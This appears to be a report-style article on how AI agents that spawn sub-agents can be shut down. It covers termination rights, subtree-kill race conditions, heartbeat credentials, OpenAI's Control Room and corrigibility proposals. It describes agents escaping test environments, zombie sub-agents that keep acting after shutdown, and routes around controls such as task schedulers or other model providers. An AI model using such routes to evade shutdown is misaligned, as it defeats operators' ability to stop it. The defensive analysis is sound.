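# Lineage-based termination rights for AI agents: letting an agent shut down every agent it created

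## What is a lineage-based termination right?

A lineage-based termination right permits an AI agent to shut down any agent that descends from it, meaning the agents it started, the agents those agents started, and so on. The phrase is a description, not an established term. Engineers and researchers working on the same problem write about termination authority, recursive shutdown or cascading stops, and they do not all have the same rule in mind. The problem is that AI agents now start other agents as part of ordinary work, and shutting down the top agent does not automatically shut down the rest.

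### Agents that start other agents

Here, an AI agent means a large language model inside software that lets it act. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes the loop that makes the model an agent. The model plans how to make progress on a task, acts through its tools, observes the outcome, and repeats these steps. The software that runs this loop is called the harness. It turns the model's text into actions and the results back into text.

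In a harness, starting another agent is an ordinary tool call. In an example from the documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, an agent with a large change to review starts a reviewer, which then starts a separate verifier for each problem it finds. An agent that starts, or "spawns", another is its parent, the new agent is the child, and two children of the same parent are siblings. The first agent in the tree is the root. The operator is the person or organisation that starts the root and is responsible for what the tree does. By default, Claude Code allows three layers of subagents below the main conversation and 20 running at once, with no limit on the total over a session. *Nested sub-agents and authentication*, the documentation of the popular open-source personal agent OpenClaw, gives a default of five layers, with at most five active children for each agent.

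In this arrangement, a child can keep running without its parent. The parent supplies the task, and from then on the child has its own context, loop and connection to the model. Some systems deliberately protect that independence. In *Prime Agent* (2026), a background service owns all the running sessions, and a session carries on when the program that created it disconnects. One configuration of Claude Code lets a subagent start helpers without waiting for them, and a helper that outlasts the subagent reports to the main conversation instead. These features are useful because they let a long job continue after a terminal window closes. They also make possible a failure that Reid and colleagues describe, in which someone terminates a supervising agent and its sub-agents go on running "invisibly and ungoverned". An agent that is still running after its parent has ended is called an orphan.

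### What stops when an agent stops

The word "agent" can refer to three different things, and a command to stop one may not stop the others. The model is the trained network, which usually runs on a provider's servers and serves many agents at once. The instance is one running agent with its own context, tools and permissions. The process is a running program that the operating system identifies by a number, which is used to signal or kill it.

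*Quine* (Ke, 2026) describes a design in which each agent instance is an ordinary process under POSIX, the common standard for Unix-like systems. The agent's process number is its identity, and it creates children with the same call that any Unix program uses. The model runs outside the process, as a remote service that keeps nothing between requests. Killing the process therefore ends that instance without affecting the model, which continues to serve the agent's siblings.

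The match is less close in other systems. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that in five out of five runs, Claude Code's command for stopping a background task reported success and deleted the task from its list while the process kept running under a new parent. This was a task rather than a sub-agent, but an agent that relies on the same list would also wrongly conclude that a child had stopped. Stopping can also be temporary. The forced stop described in Cloudflare's *Sub agents* kills the running instance immediately but preserves its storage, and the next call to that sub-agent starts it again. In Claude Code, a subagent stopped by another agent resumes when it receives a message. If the user stopped it, a message from an agent cannot restart it unless the user has resumed it first.

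A right to terminate must specify what can be terminated. In this report, it is the instance, which the holder may stop from acting. Deleting the instance's stored memory is a further step, and withdrawing the model from service is a separate matter.

### Right, ability, duty and disposition

A right to terminate is a recognised permission to shut an agent down, which is different from the ability to do so. A parent agent whose stop command fails silently still has the right, while an agent with command-line access to a shared machine may be able to kill a process it has no right to kill. Developers do not promise that the right and the ability will always match. Anthropic, for example, lists shutdown behaviour among the known limitations of its agent teams, in which several Claude Code instances work together.

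Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026) make the same distinction in *When Child Inherits*, in a remark on their formal model of agent networks. They write that the model captures the intended policy, which practical systems may violate because of badly assigned capabilities or missing access control. An agent that stops another agent in violation of the policy has the ability to do so but not the right.

A termination right lets an agent shut down its children but doesn't require it to. Reid and colleagues recommend recursive shutdown, which is a duty and therefore stronger: an orchestrator (an agent that hands out work to others) must signal its sub-agents to shut down whenever it is itself shut down. An agent with only a right could instead let a child finish a useful piece of work, or forget about the child entirely.

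An agent's disposition determines what it would in fact do. An agent might hold the right and have a working stop command but never use it. Whether an agent accepts being stopped depends on its corrigibility, which is its disposition to accept correction and shutdown and not to undermine either.

### The formal model in *When Child Inherits*

Cai and colleagues represent a network of agents as a directed graph, with a root agent a₀ and an arrow from each parent to each of its children. Every agent a has a set of capabilities, κ(a). The capability "spawn" lets an agent create a child, which is added to the graph with an arrow from its parent, and the capability "kill" lets an agent terminate a child.

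They assume that every agent except the root has exactly one parent. A session lives inside one conversation window, such as a single chat, and information does not cross between windows, so they consider it impractical for parents to share a child. If every agent is also reachable from the root, the graph is a tree. The model does not cover systems in which an agent has several parents.

Agent b is a descendant of agent a if there is a directed path, or chain of spawnings, from a to b. The path from an agent to its child has one arrow, and the path to its grandchild has two.

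Their Definition 8 sets out the default termination authority. With "edge" for a parent-to-child arrow, it reads:

Terminate(a, b) ⇒ kill ∈ κ(a) ∧ ((a, b) is an edge ∨ a = a₀)

Under the formula, a may terminate b only if a has the kill capability and is either b's direct parent or the root. The implication runs only one way, so these conditions are necessary but may not be sufficient. The formula does not use the concept of descendants, although the paper defines it just beforehand.

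In the sentence after the formula, Cai and colleagues explain it as meaning that the direct parent and the root may terminate "any of their descendants". The sentence and the formula agree for the root, since every other agent in the tree descends from it. They differ for an agent in the middle of the tree, because the sentence lets it terminate its grandchildren and the formula does not. Read literally, the sentence gives the right to every ancestor, because any agent with descendants is the direct parent of at least one of them.

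The rest of the paper favours the formula. The security condition on termination repeats it word for word. The proposed defence is a central registry of what each agent may do, which permits one agent to kill another only if a parent-to-child edge connects them. The model lets an explicit authorisation override the default, so an operator could in principle grant a grandparent the right, but the registry rules this out for every agent below the root. *When Child Inherits* therefore supports giving the right to the parent and the root, but offers only weak support for extending it to every ancestor.

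### Three rules on one tree

The choice matters a great deal even in a small tree of agents. An operator starts root agent A. A spawns B and C, B spawns D, and D spawns E.

```
A
├── B
│   └── D
│       └── E
└── C
```

Suppose E is misbehaving or no longer needed. Three simple rules could determine who may stop it. The direct-parent rule lets only an agent's parent stop it, the any-ancestor rule lets any agent on the path above it do so, and the root rule lets only the root do so. The table adds the formula from Definition 8, assuming that every agent has the kill capability.

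| Rule | Who may stop E while D is running | Who may stop E once D has ended |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-parent rule | D | No agent |
| Any-ancestor rule | D, B and A | B and A |
| Root rule | A | A |
| Formula of Cai and colleagues | D and A | A |

C is not in the table because no chain of spawnings leads from C to E. E never acquires a right over D, since the right covers only an agent's descendants. The operator is outside the tree, and none of these rules takes away its power to stop what it runs.

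The advantage of the direct-parent rule is that D gave E its task, so D is best placed to judge whether the task still needs doing. But the rule fails when D crashes or finishes before E, leaving E an orphan. A system can give the orphan a new parent, as Unix does with processes, or it can prevent orphans in the first place. *L3M* (2026) describes a runtime for agents that extend themselves, in which retiring an agent also retires everything below it. The runtime has three grades of permission to spawn: off, "drive" and "persist". A parent with the "drive" grade may start only children that retire when the call that started them returns, so if D had that grade, E could not outlive the call.

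Under the root rule, it makes no difference whether D is still running, but if A ends and the others keep running, no agent in the tree may stop any of them. A may also know very little about E. In OpenClaw, each agent sees reports only from its direct children, so A would learn of E's work only through B's summary of D's summary.

The main advantage of the any-ancestor rule is that it still works after the loss of any single ancestor. Its drawback is that three agents, not one, may now end E's work, and B may do so while D is still waiting for the result. The rule also depends on good records, because the path from B to E runs through D. If the system erases D's entry when D ends, the graph no longer contains that path, and B loses its right. *When Child Inherits* specifies how a spawning changes the graph but gives no rule for a termination. Some working systems avoid this problem. *Prime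 Agent* keeps stable identifiers for sessions and their parents even after it has unloaded a session. In *L3M*, a child's name is nested under its parent's name, like a folder inside a folder, so anyone who has E's name can read its ancestry from it.

### An any-ancestor rule on paper: hyperhive

The system hyperhive, which runs many agents in separate containers, has a written version of the any-ancestor rule. Its developers describe the system in vibec0re's *we are the wired* as a swarm "built in the open". A table in its documentation, *Agent hierarchy & privileges*, lists who may perform each operation. It allows "any ancestor" to kill, start, restart or update any descendant, read its logs and propose changes to its configuration, so termination is one of several management powers that ancestors hold.

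The table describes a plan. Its heading includes the words "once ancestor-based enforcement lands", and its status was the same in versions from the end of August and early September 2026. For now, requests to kill an agent work only through the communication channel of the manager, an agent named "ruth". The manager's authority comes from its role, not from lineage, so this arrangement differs from the root rule. In hyperhive's example, "ruth" and "alice" are both roots and "bob" is a child of "alice", so the manager is an ancestor of neither "alice" nor "bob", yet only its channel accepts requests to stop them. hyperhive is evidence that somebody has worked out an any-ancestor rule in some detail, but it doesn't yet show how such a rule performs.

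In hyperhive, the tree is stored in a central file rather than in each agent's own settings, so that no agent can claim a parent without that parent's consent. When an agent's request for a sub-agent is approved, the system records the requester as the parent. The operator can later move any agent to a new parent, but the software refuses a move that would make an agent its own ancestor. An "ancestor" is therefore any agent above another in the current file, whether or not it started that agent.

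If the file is missing or unreadable, the system treats every agent as a root. The developers call this a safe way to fail because no agent gains power over another by accident. Under the planned rule, however, no agent would have an ancestor with the right to stop it, so the operator would have to do all the stopping until someone restored the file.

### What the right is meant to achieve

The most modest purpose of the right is clean-up. An agent that starts five search agents and gets its answer from the first no longer needs the other four, which keep using computing time and holding whatever permissions they received. The parent has this information before any person does. Reid and colleagues warn that agents act faster and in greater numbers than human reviewers can follow, and an operator who had to approve the end of every unneeded helper would soon stop reading the requests closely.

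A second aim is to limit runaway spawning, where agents start agents faster than the task requires. Developers mostly handle this with caps. OpenClaw limits each agent to five active children to prevent what it calls "runaway fan-out" from a single orchestrator. Over five layers of nesting, that limit still allows 3,905 sub-agents (5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125), so a separate global cap, eight by default, limits how many run at once. Claude Code's limit of 20 blocks the next spawn, but Anthropic notes that the running total can exceed it because resuming a finished subagent does not count against the check. Caps like these block or delay new work, while a termination right lets an agent's ancestor end agents that are already running. The right is much less useful when the ancestor is itself the agent that won't stop spawning, because then only someone higher up can intervene.

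The right also requires a record of which agent started which, and the same record can trace an action back to a person. The companion report to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists traceable identity and interruptibility among its ten principles for managing agents, and a lineage record can serve both. In *L3M*, the chain begins with a grant from a human that no agent can alter. It has to begin with a person or an organisation because, as Reid and colleagues point out, nobody can sanction an AI system or hold it accountable for what it does. If E deletes a customer's files, the record leads from E through D and B to A, and from A to the operator. B may have had a chance to prevent the damage by stopping E, but the operator has to answer to the customer.

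## How can a whole tree of agents be stopped, and how reliably?

An operator or an authorized agent can stop a tree of agents either by ending the programs they run in or by withdrawing something they need to act, such as a credential or access to the model. Ending the programs works well on a single computer, where the operating system keeps track of all of them. Withdrawing access suits agents that run on many machines, but it takes effect after a delay and leaves the programs running.

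### Processes, orphans and control groups

On Unix-like systems such as Linux, a process creates another by copying itself, which is called forking. The kernel, the core of the operating system, records the process number of the new process's parent. The signal SIGTERM is a request for a process to end, and the program may tidy up first or ignore it. SIGKILL ends the process whether or not the program is ready.

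A signal to one process does not reach the processes it has started. If someone kills agent B's process, its child D normally keeps running as an orphan. The kernel gives D a new parent, usually process number 1, the first process on the machine. The new parent collects D's exit status when D ends, but it has no record of D's purpose and no instruction to stop it. Because the kernel records only the current parent, the change also erases the evidence that B started D.

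Linux can stop several processes together if they belong to the same control group, or cgroup. A new process starts in its parent's group and stays there when the parent dies. Since kernel version 5.14, released in 2021, an administrator can write the digit 1 to a group's `cgroup.kill` file, and the kernel sends SIGKILL to every process in that group and in any group nested inside it, including processes created while the operation is under way. An operator who puts each agent in a group nested inside its parent's group can therefore kill agent B and all its descendants with one command, without stopping B's sibling C.

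A control group covers only one machine, and a new process joins the group of the process that forked it. If an agent asks a container service or a task scheduler to run a program, the new process is a child of that service and belongs to the service's group. The kernel has no record that the agent caused it to exist. Stopping the agent's group therefore doesn't stop that process, or any child the agent started on another computer.

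### Subtree termination and its race condition

Where the kernel can't do the job, the harness has to. Subtree termination, which means shutting down an agent and all its descendants in one operation, takes four steps:

1. Block new spawning anywhere in the subtree.
2. List the agent and all its descendants.
3. Stop every agent on the list.
4. Check that none is still running, and return to step 2 if one is.

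The harness should block new spawning even though the agents are about to stop anyway. The tree from the previous section, in which B is the parent of D and D is the parent of E, shows why. Suppose each agent is a Unix process and the harness tries to stop B's branch without this block.

| Time | Event | Still running in B's branch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The harness lists B, D and E | B, D, E |
| 2 | D spawns F | B, D, E, F |
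| 3 | The harness kills B, D and E | F |
| 4 | The harness searches for descendants of B and finds none | F |

This is a race condition, an error that depends on the order of two events. If D had spawned F a moment earlier, the list would have included it. The search at time 4 fails because F's recorded parent is now process 1, so no path leads from B to F. The harness reports success, and F keeps running with the task and permissions D gave it.

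Blocking spawning first removes the problem, because the set of descendants can then only shrink. It also helps if the harness keeps its own permanent record of ancestry, including that D started F, because the search at time 4 then finds F and another round can stop it. Without a block, repeated rounds will eventually clear the branch, but only if the harness stops agents faster than they spawn new ones.

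The harness must handle any spawning already in progress when it applies the block. D may have asked for F just before the block, and the harness may still be preparing F's files when it draws up the list. Either F must appear on the list or the request must fail. On one machine, the harness can ensure this with a lock that prevents it from spawning an agent and applying the block at the same time. With several machines, it needs each one to confirm that the block is in place, and a machine that doesn't answer may still be starting agents.

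The order in which the harness stops agents also matters. If it works from the top down and crashes halfway, it leaves orphans. Working from the bottom up avoids that, but the parents stay active the longest, and a parent often reacts to a failed child by starting another. Ke describes this as normal supervision in Quine, where a parent reads a failed child's error messages and decides whether to retry, skip the work or escalate. Blocking spawning beforehand is therefore especially important when the harness stops the deepest agents first.

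### How Quine, L3M and OpenClaw stop a subtree

Quine runs its agents as Unix processes and relies on the operating system, whose kernel limits hold even if an agent tries to fork endlessly. The paper describes no built-in way to stop a subtree. In one of Ke's trial runs, an agent had to search 1,000 files in eight turns. It started ten workers, some of which started others, and the tree reached 36 agents on three levels. Killing only the root would end one process and leave up to 35 running. Ke writes that an agent's exit "releases" child processes it isn't waiting for, but on Unix those children can keep running after the parent gives them up. To make the whole tree stoppable, an operator would have to place the root in a control group before it started any children.

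In Quine, an agent that is running out of context can replace itself with a fresh copy that keeps the same process number, which makes it easier to stop. In one run an agent did this nine times, and anyone who had noted the number at the start could still have used it to kill the final copy.

In *L3M*, an agent consists of records in Git, the version-control system. Killing its process would stop it only temporarily, because a background program restarts it when a message arrives or a timer runs out. To stop an agent permanently, the runtime "retires" it by deleting its working directory and the record of its permissions, after which nothing can run as that agent again. The runtime retires any descendants first, starting with the deepest. It keeps the log of what each agent did so that people can still investigate.

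*L3M* also lets an agent set up a termination in advance. Each agent can have hooks, small functions that respond to events such as a message or a missed deadline, and a hook can propose retiring a child. The harness checks that this response is allowed for that event and then carries it out without another call to the model.

According to OpenClaw's guide to sub-agents, the command `/stop` in a chat ends the current session and all active sub-agent runs below it, and killing a single sub-agent also stops its children. Agents that are allowed to spawn others get a tool for managing their children, while agents at the bottom of the tree do not. The guide gives a default depth of one layer and a maximum of five, whereas *Nested sub-agents and authentication* gives five as the default.

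The cascade could also miss long runs. After a certain time, OpenClaw stops counting a run with no recorded end as active and drops it from the list of sub-agents. Most such runs have probably crashed, but OpenClaw sets no time limit on runs by default, so some could still be working. The stop command will miss them if it relies on the same information as the list.

The other feature is automatic recovery after a restart. OpenClaw's sub-agents share one background program, the gateway, which an operator in a hurry might shut down to stop them all. But after a restart, OpenClaw looks for children that the shutdown interrupted and sends them a message to resume. It stops resuming a child only after repeated recoveries in quick succession. This is sensible protection against crashes, but an operator who wants the agents to stay stopped has to use the stop command instead of shutting down the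 gateway.

### Withdrawing authority

Authority revocation withdraws the credentials, permissions or model access that an agent needs to act. The agent may keep running, but it is a much smaller problem if it can't do anything. This method works without finding the agent's process, but it requires knowing which permissions the agent has and being able to withdraw them separately. OpenClaw can't yet fully do this. A sub-agent can have its own credentials, but it can always fall back on the main agent's, so removing its own may change very little.

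Commercial products for revocation also leave gaps. Okta, which manages logins and access rights for businesses, offers what it calls a kill switch for AI agents. An administrator must manually disable the agent's record, the linked application and the server that issues its access tokens. Neither a policy violation nor strange behaviour triggers this automatically. The procedure stops the agent from obtaining new tokens, but a token it already holds may keep working until it expires, unless the service that receives the token checks with the issuer each time.

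The seL4 microkernel, a small operating-system kernel with a mathematical proof that its code meets its specification, handles revocation more thoroughly. A program in seL4 can use an object, such as a region of memory or a communication channel, only if it holds a capability for it, which is an unforgeable token stored by the kernel. The holder can derive further capabilities from it and pass them on, and the kernel records each derivation in a capability derivation tree. When the holder revokes a capability, the kernel deletes everything derived from it, one capability at a time, but leaves the capability itself in place. The holder doesn't need to know who received the derived capabilities.

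In seL4, running programs are built out of unused memory, so revoking capabilities for memory could stop a whole tree of agents. Suppose B holds a capability for a region of unused memory and gives part of the region to D, which gives part of its share to E. If B revokes the capability for its region, D and E lose the memory they run in and cease to exist. If only D's capability disappears, E's moves up to sit directly below B's, so B can still revoke it and the orphan problem doesn't arise.

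This amounts to an any-ancestor rule enforced by the kernel, but only for memory. For most other objects, the derivation tree has only one level below the original capability, so a copy made from a copy counts as its sibling, and only the holder of the original can revoke them all. seL4 also controls only what happens on its own machine. An AI agent's permissions are typically held by outside services, such as a code repository, a payment provider or a company database, and no single kernel can delete them all.

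### Heartbeat credentials

*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) proposes a way to cut off a tree of agents across many services without sending the agents a message. Deochake works at SentinelOne, a cybersecurity company, and the test results are Deochake's own.

Deochake gives the example of a coding assistant that starts 50 sub-agents to repair a large program, each with an access token valid for an hour. The assistant begins to produce faulty code, and the operator shuts it down. The 50 sub-agents go on submitting changes until their tokens expire. Deochake calls them zombie agents. (In Unix, a zombie is almost the opposite, a process that has ended but is still listed because its parent hasn't collected its exit status.)

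The proposed remedy makes a child's credential useless without a recent signed message from its parent, called a heartbeat. When the parent stops, the heartbeats stop too, and the credential goes stale. The protocol works as follows:

1. **Setup.** The parent derives a secret key for the child and issues it a credential. The credential contains a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the parent's public heartbeat key combined with the child's identifier. Each service that the child will use keeps a copy of the parent's public key.
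2. **Heartbeat.** Time is divided into short intervals called epochs. In each epoch, the parent signs a message containing the epoch's number and sends it to its children. The message is about 168 bytes long.
3. **Request.** When the child wants to use a service, the service sends it a random number. The child signs this number together with the epoch and the parent's signature, and returns the result.
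4. **Check.** The service accepts the request only if the heartbeat is recent, the parent's signature is valid, the hash matches this parent and this child, and the child's own signature is valid.

The check uses only a clock and the stored key, so it works even when the service has lost contact with the operator. The longest time that a child can still gain access after its parent stops is

W_z ≤ W_max + Δ_h + ε

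Here Δ_h is the length of an epoch, W_max is the maximum age of a valid heartbeat, and ε is the largest difference between the clocks. Deochake recommends 10-second epochs and uses a maximum age of 30 seconds, which gives a limit of 40 seconds plus ε.

The extra epoch comes from rounding. Suppose a parent signs a heartbeat at second 100, the start of epoch 10, and stops immediately. The service accepts heartbeats up to three epochs old, so this one works until epoch 13 ends at second 140, which gives the child 40 more seconds. If the parent had stopped at second 109, the child would have had 31 seconds.

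### How depth affects the limit

The formula has no term for depth, which implies that a great-grandchild loses access as quickly as a child. But the checking procedure in the paper covers only the direct parent's heartbeat. Suppose A stops in the chain from A through B and D to E. B loses access within 40 seconds, but its program is still running and it has its own heartbeat key, so it could keep signing heartbeats for D, and D for E. On this reading, only B would lose access.

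Two changes could close the gap. A service could require a fresh heartbeat from every ancestor up to the root, so B, D and E would all lose access within 40 seconds. Alternatively, each agent's software could stop sending heartbeats once its parent's had expired. The delays would then add up, reaching 40 seconds for B, 80 for D and 120 for E.

Deochake's design seems to require the check on every ancestor, because the paper says that the number of signatures to verify grows in proportion to depth. The measurements also suggest this. In a test with 49 agents on four levels and a calculated limit of 20 seconds, the last agents on the three levels below the root lost access 16.0, 16.0 and 15.4 seconds after it stopped. If the delays had added up, the deepest agents would have kept access much longer.

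A smaller test fits the formula less well. In a three-level hierarchy, the grandchild lost access after 8.16 seconds, when the calculated limit was 8. Deochake counts this test as passed. The clocks or the timing of the test requests could account for the small excess, but it remains an unexplained breach of a limit that Deochake calls deterministic.

### How well heartbeat credentials work

The test most relevant to termination used five worker agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. With ordinary one-hour tokens, the workers made 175 more tool calls in the 44.7 seconds after the orchestrator stopped, and their tokens would have remained valid for almost an hour. With heartbeat credentials, they made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and none after that. This is a large improvement, but 48 calls are enough to delete a database or send many emails.

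In another test, Deochake told a worker to ignore all authentication errors and continue. With only guardrails (software that screens an agent's inputs and outputs), the worker made 20 tool calls after the shutdown. With heartbeat credentials, the services refused all ten of its attempts, so the shutdown didn't depend on the worker's willingness to stop. The paper's claim of zero calls after revocation applies once the heartbeat has expired, and the 48 calls in the other test came before then.

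The headline 90-fold reduction compared with OAuth 2.0, the common standard for access tokens, also deserves some caution, because it compares the 40-second limit with a token that lasts an hour and that nobody cancels early. Compared with certificates that expire after five minutes, the reduction would be 7.5-fold.

The protocol added only 0.71% to the total time of five typical coding tasks, and each check took the same time with 10,000 agents as with ten. All 10,000 were children of one parent, so the test covered a wide tree but didn't measure how the protocol handles a deep one. Deochake ran the benchmarks on a single desktop computer and lists large deployments across several regions as untested.

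Its main drawback is that healthy agents can lose access. If a network fault holds up heartbeats for 40 seconds, the whole tree freezes. In a simulation where a tenth of heartbeats were lost at random, services wrongly refused 0.15% of requests. Sending heartbeats three epochs ahead reduced this to 0.01%. But a child that holds three future heartbeats can use them after its parent has stopped, which by the same arithmetic extends the limit from 40 seconds to 70. A service whose clock runs 30 seconds slow also extends the limit by 30 seconds.

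The protocol also makes it harder for a parent to stop just one child. Deochake says the parent can stop sending that child heartbeats, so that its access lapses while its siblings continue. But all the children receive the same heartbeat, which doesn't name its recipient. A sibling could forward it, and in one of the paper's delivery methods, agents routinely forward heartbeats to one another. The excluded child could then use the forwarded heartbeat with its own valid key to pass every check. To stop one child reliably, the parent would need a separate heartbeat for each child, or a list of excluded children that the services consult.

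Stopping a whole branch is more dependable, provided its top agent has actually stopped. The protocol reduces the problem of stopping 50 agents to stopping one. If the command to stop that agent fails silently, as Claude Code's command for background tasks did in *Ring-0 by Default*, the heartbeats continue and all 50 children keep their access. A parent also stops sending heartbeats when it finishes normally, so any helper meant to outlive it loses access unless something else takes over the signing.

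Deochake presents the protocol as a way to meet the EU AI Act's requirements for human oversight and shutdown of high-risk systems. It would help an operator show how long agents can keep using protected services, but not that the agents had stopped. Their programs keep running and can still use anything that doesn't require a heartbeat, including files on their own machine.

### OpenAI's Control Room

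Another way to stop an agent is to cut off its access to the model it runs on. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that does this for the company's research jobs, including training runs, evaluations and data processing. OpenAI built it in a year when its agents had escaped their test environments, most notably in the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

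ETV Bharat's *Explained* (2026) describes how a job can be stopped through Control Room. When a researcher starts a job, the job registers with Control Room and receives an identifier. Registration links the job to an approved safety case, a documented argument that the work is safe enough to run. The job attaches its identifier to each request for model output. Before responding, the inference engine, which runs the model, checks with Control Room whether the job is still authorised. If a person or a monitoring system has ordered a stop, the job is no longer authorised and the engine rejects the request.

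Refusing model requests by job identifier avoids the race condition in subtree termination, at least within one job. An agent created during the stop also needs the model, and the engine refuses its requests if they carry the same job identifier. Nobody has to list the agents or find their processes.

The stop can take up to 35 seconds from when Control Room receives the instruction to when further progress is impossible, according to OpenAI's statement in The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*. The delay occurs because the system copes with the volume of traffic by caching recent permissions and reusing them for a short time, instead of looking up each one afresh. Heartbeat credentials have a window of similar length for much the same reason, since both let a system act on a permission that was valid a few seconds ago. OpenAI says it is working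 to reduce its delay to zero.

The job's own code keeps running after the stop. Its requests for model output will fail, but it can still do anything that doesn't need a model. If an agent has already started a script that copies files to another server, the copying continues even though Control Room blocks the job's model requests. Someone still has to end the remaining processes, though they can do so without an agent working against them.

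OpenAI put the control in the inference engines because research code is a poor place for it. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that the company's research jobs are decentralised and change often, while the engines have fewer and more uniform code paths. If each job had to contain its own stop mechanism, one badly written job would be enough to defeat the system.

Control Room also fails closed, meaning the engines refuse requests if the service breaks down. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), a report from a Chinese news site, adds that the same happens if someone switches the service off or tampers with it. This rule covers all research jobs on frontier models, and OpenAI is extending it to other research. OpenAI serves models to customers on separate infrastructure, which Raj describes as more centralised and already equipped with ways to take a model offline.

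Control Room stops whole jobs rather than individual agents, which limits its use for a lineage-based right. If A and all its descendants share one job identifier, a stop ends the whole tree, and B can't use it to end E while sparing D. To support that, Control Room would need a separate identifier for each agent and a record of which agent created it. The record would also matter if an agent managed to register a second job, because the new job would have its own identifier and stopping the old job wouldn't affect it.

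Most of the time between a problem and a stop may pass before Control Room receives any instruction. In an earlier account of its safeguards, OpenAI said that when its monitors flag an activity, the responsible team has 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false and should otherwise pause the activity. If a team used all of that time and the stop then took 35 seconds, the stop would account for about 2% of the total. Control Room may shorten this delay, because monitoring systems can now trigger a stop automatically in serious cases. Deochake acknowledges that the heartbeat protocol has the same limitation, since its clock starts only when someone shuts down the parent.

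There is little outside evidence on how Control Room performs. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results, no count of stopped jobs and no figures on false alarms. The 35-second figure comes from OpenAI, and only OpenAI can observe the system.

### What no stop can undo

Stopping an agent does not reverse what it has already done, such as sending an email or making a payment. *L3M* goes further than most systems here, because it keeps a journal of file changes and can restore earlier versions. But it can't take back anything that has left the machine, such as a web request or code pushed to an outside repository. So if it can neither undo an action nor confine it in advance, it sends the action to a reviewer before it happens.

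An abrupt stop can also leave work half done. Suppose an agent orders a payment and is stopped before it records the result. A successor that reads the log will see an unpaid bill and may pay it again. *L3M* records each action before starting it, so the successor can see that a payment was in progress but not whether the bank carried it out. The successor has to check with the bank, or the bank has to recognise the repeated request and ignore it. In Deochake's protocol, the parent can instead send a final heartbeat that tells its children to shut down in an orderly way. This works only if the children receive the message and act on it, so the expiry of ordinary heartbeats remains the fallback.

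Each method also works only within a certain scope. A control group contains only the processes that started inside it, heartbeat credentials matter only for services that check them, and Control Room governs only requests to OpenAI's own research engines. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so there is "no single plug to pull". Companies are therefore combining methods that detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and shut down the resources the agents depend on.

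Combining methods helps when one covers a gap in another. An agent can escape its control group by starting a program through a task scheduler, but it will still lose access to the model if its requests go through an engine that checks job identifiers. However, if the agent has a password for a different model provider, the program can send its requests there, and neither the control group nor the engine will stop it.

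## What do corrigibility and shutdown-button proposals require of agents that create agents?

Work on corrigibility has dealt with created agents from the beginning. An agent counts as corrigible only if the agents it builds accept shutdown too. Researchers mostly study this with mathematical models in which an agent maximises a numerical score, called its utility, and a person can stop it with a shutdown button. These proposals concern the point when a parent decides what kind of agent to create and whether anyone will be able to stop it, whereas the methods in the previous section stop agents that already exist.

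### The 2015 desiderata

The standard account comes from *Corrigibility* (2015) by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Stuart Armstrong and Eliezer Yudkowsky. They imagine an agent with one utility function for its normal task and another that rewards shutting down, and they look for a way to combine the two into a single function, U. Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, lists their five conditions, which in slightly simpler words are:

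1. U must give the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. U must not give it an incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. U must not give it an incentive to press the button itself or cause someone else to.
4. U must give it an incentive to build sub-agents and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent should pursue its normal task.

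A successor is an agent that replaces its creator, such as a rewritten version of it, while a sub-agent works alongside its creator.

The fourth condition closes a loophole in the first three. Suppose an operator tells root agent A to shut down, and A stops. A never interfered with the button, so it meets the first three conditions. But if A had already started B, with the same goal and no means of stopping it, the shutdown achieves little. The 2015 paper also gives an informal definition, quoted in *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023), that requires an agent to preserve its programmers' ability to shut the system down "even as the system creates new subsystems or self-modifies". New agents must themselves be corrigible, so the requirement applies to every agent in the tree.

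Unlike a lineage-based termination right, this requirement only makes a created agent obey commands from the programmers. B could meet the 2015 conditions and still ignore an order to stop from A, its parent. The third condition also limits how A could use a termination right. If one button stops the whole tree, A can't use it to stop B without also shutting itself down, so A needs a way to stop B's branch alone.

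### Utility indifference

Overcorrecting to meet either the second or the third condition can violate the other, as Holtman shows with a simulated car factory. The agent running the factory earns 2 points for each petrol car until the public presses a "stop petrol cars" button, and loses 2 points for each one after that. An electric car earns 1 point before or after the press. The agent can also give up a tenth of its production to lobby for an earlier or later press. An agent with any lobbying power used it to delay the press. When Holtman raised the post-press reward for electric cars to exactly 2 points, the lobbying stopped. At 2.5 points, the agent lobbied for an earlier press.

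Utility indifference, which Armstrong proposed in 2010, makes the agent calculate the balance itself. The agent receives its normal task score, R_N, if nobody presses the button. If somebody does, it receives its shutdown score, R_S, plus a compensation f:

f = E[R_N | no press] − E[R_S | press]

E is the expected value. Suppose A expects 100 points from its task if it keeps running and 10 for an orderly shutdown. The compensation for shutting down is then 90 points, so A expects 100 points either way and gains nothing by hiding or pressing the button.

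The same compensation removes A's reason to care whether its children can be stopped. Carey and Everitt explain that a utility-indifferent agent makes its earlier decisions as if nobody will press the button. Suppose A expects 100 points from its task if it starts B without a stop mechanism. Adding one would use resources and reduce this to 99. The mechanism is useful only if somebody presses the button, and A ignores that possibility, so it builds B without one. If somebody then presses the button and B keeps running, the compensation makes up for any loss in A's shutdown score.

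In this example, A leaves out B's stop mechanism because it uses resources without helping A's goal, not because A wants to resist shutdown. If stoppable agents took fewer resources to build, A would build those instead. Holtman reports that the 2015 paper proves its own designs fail the fourth condition and concludes that the problem remains wide open.

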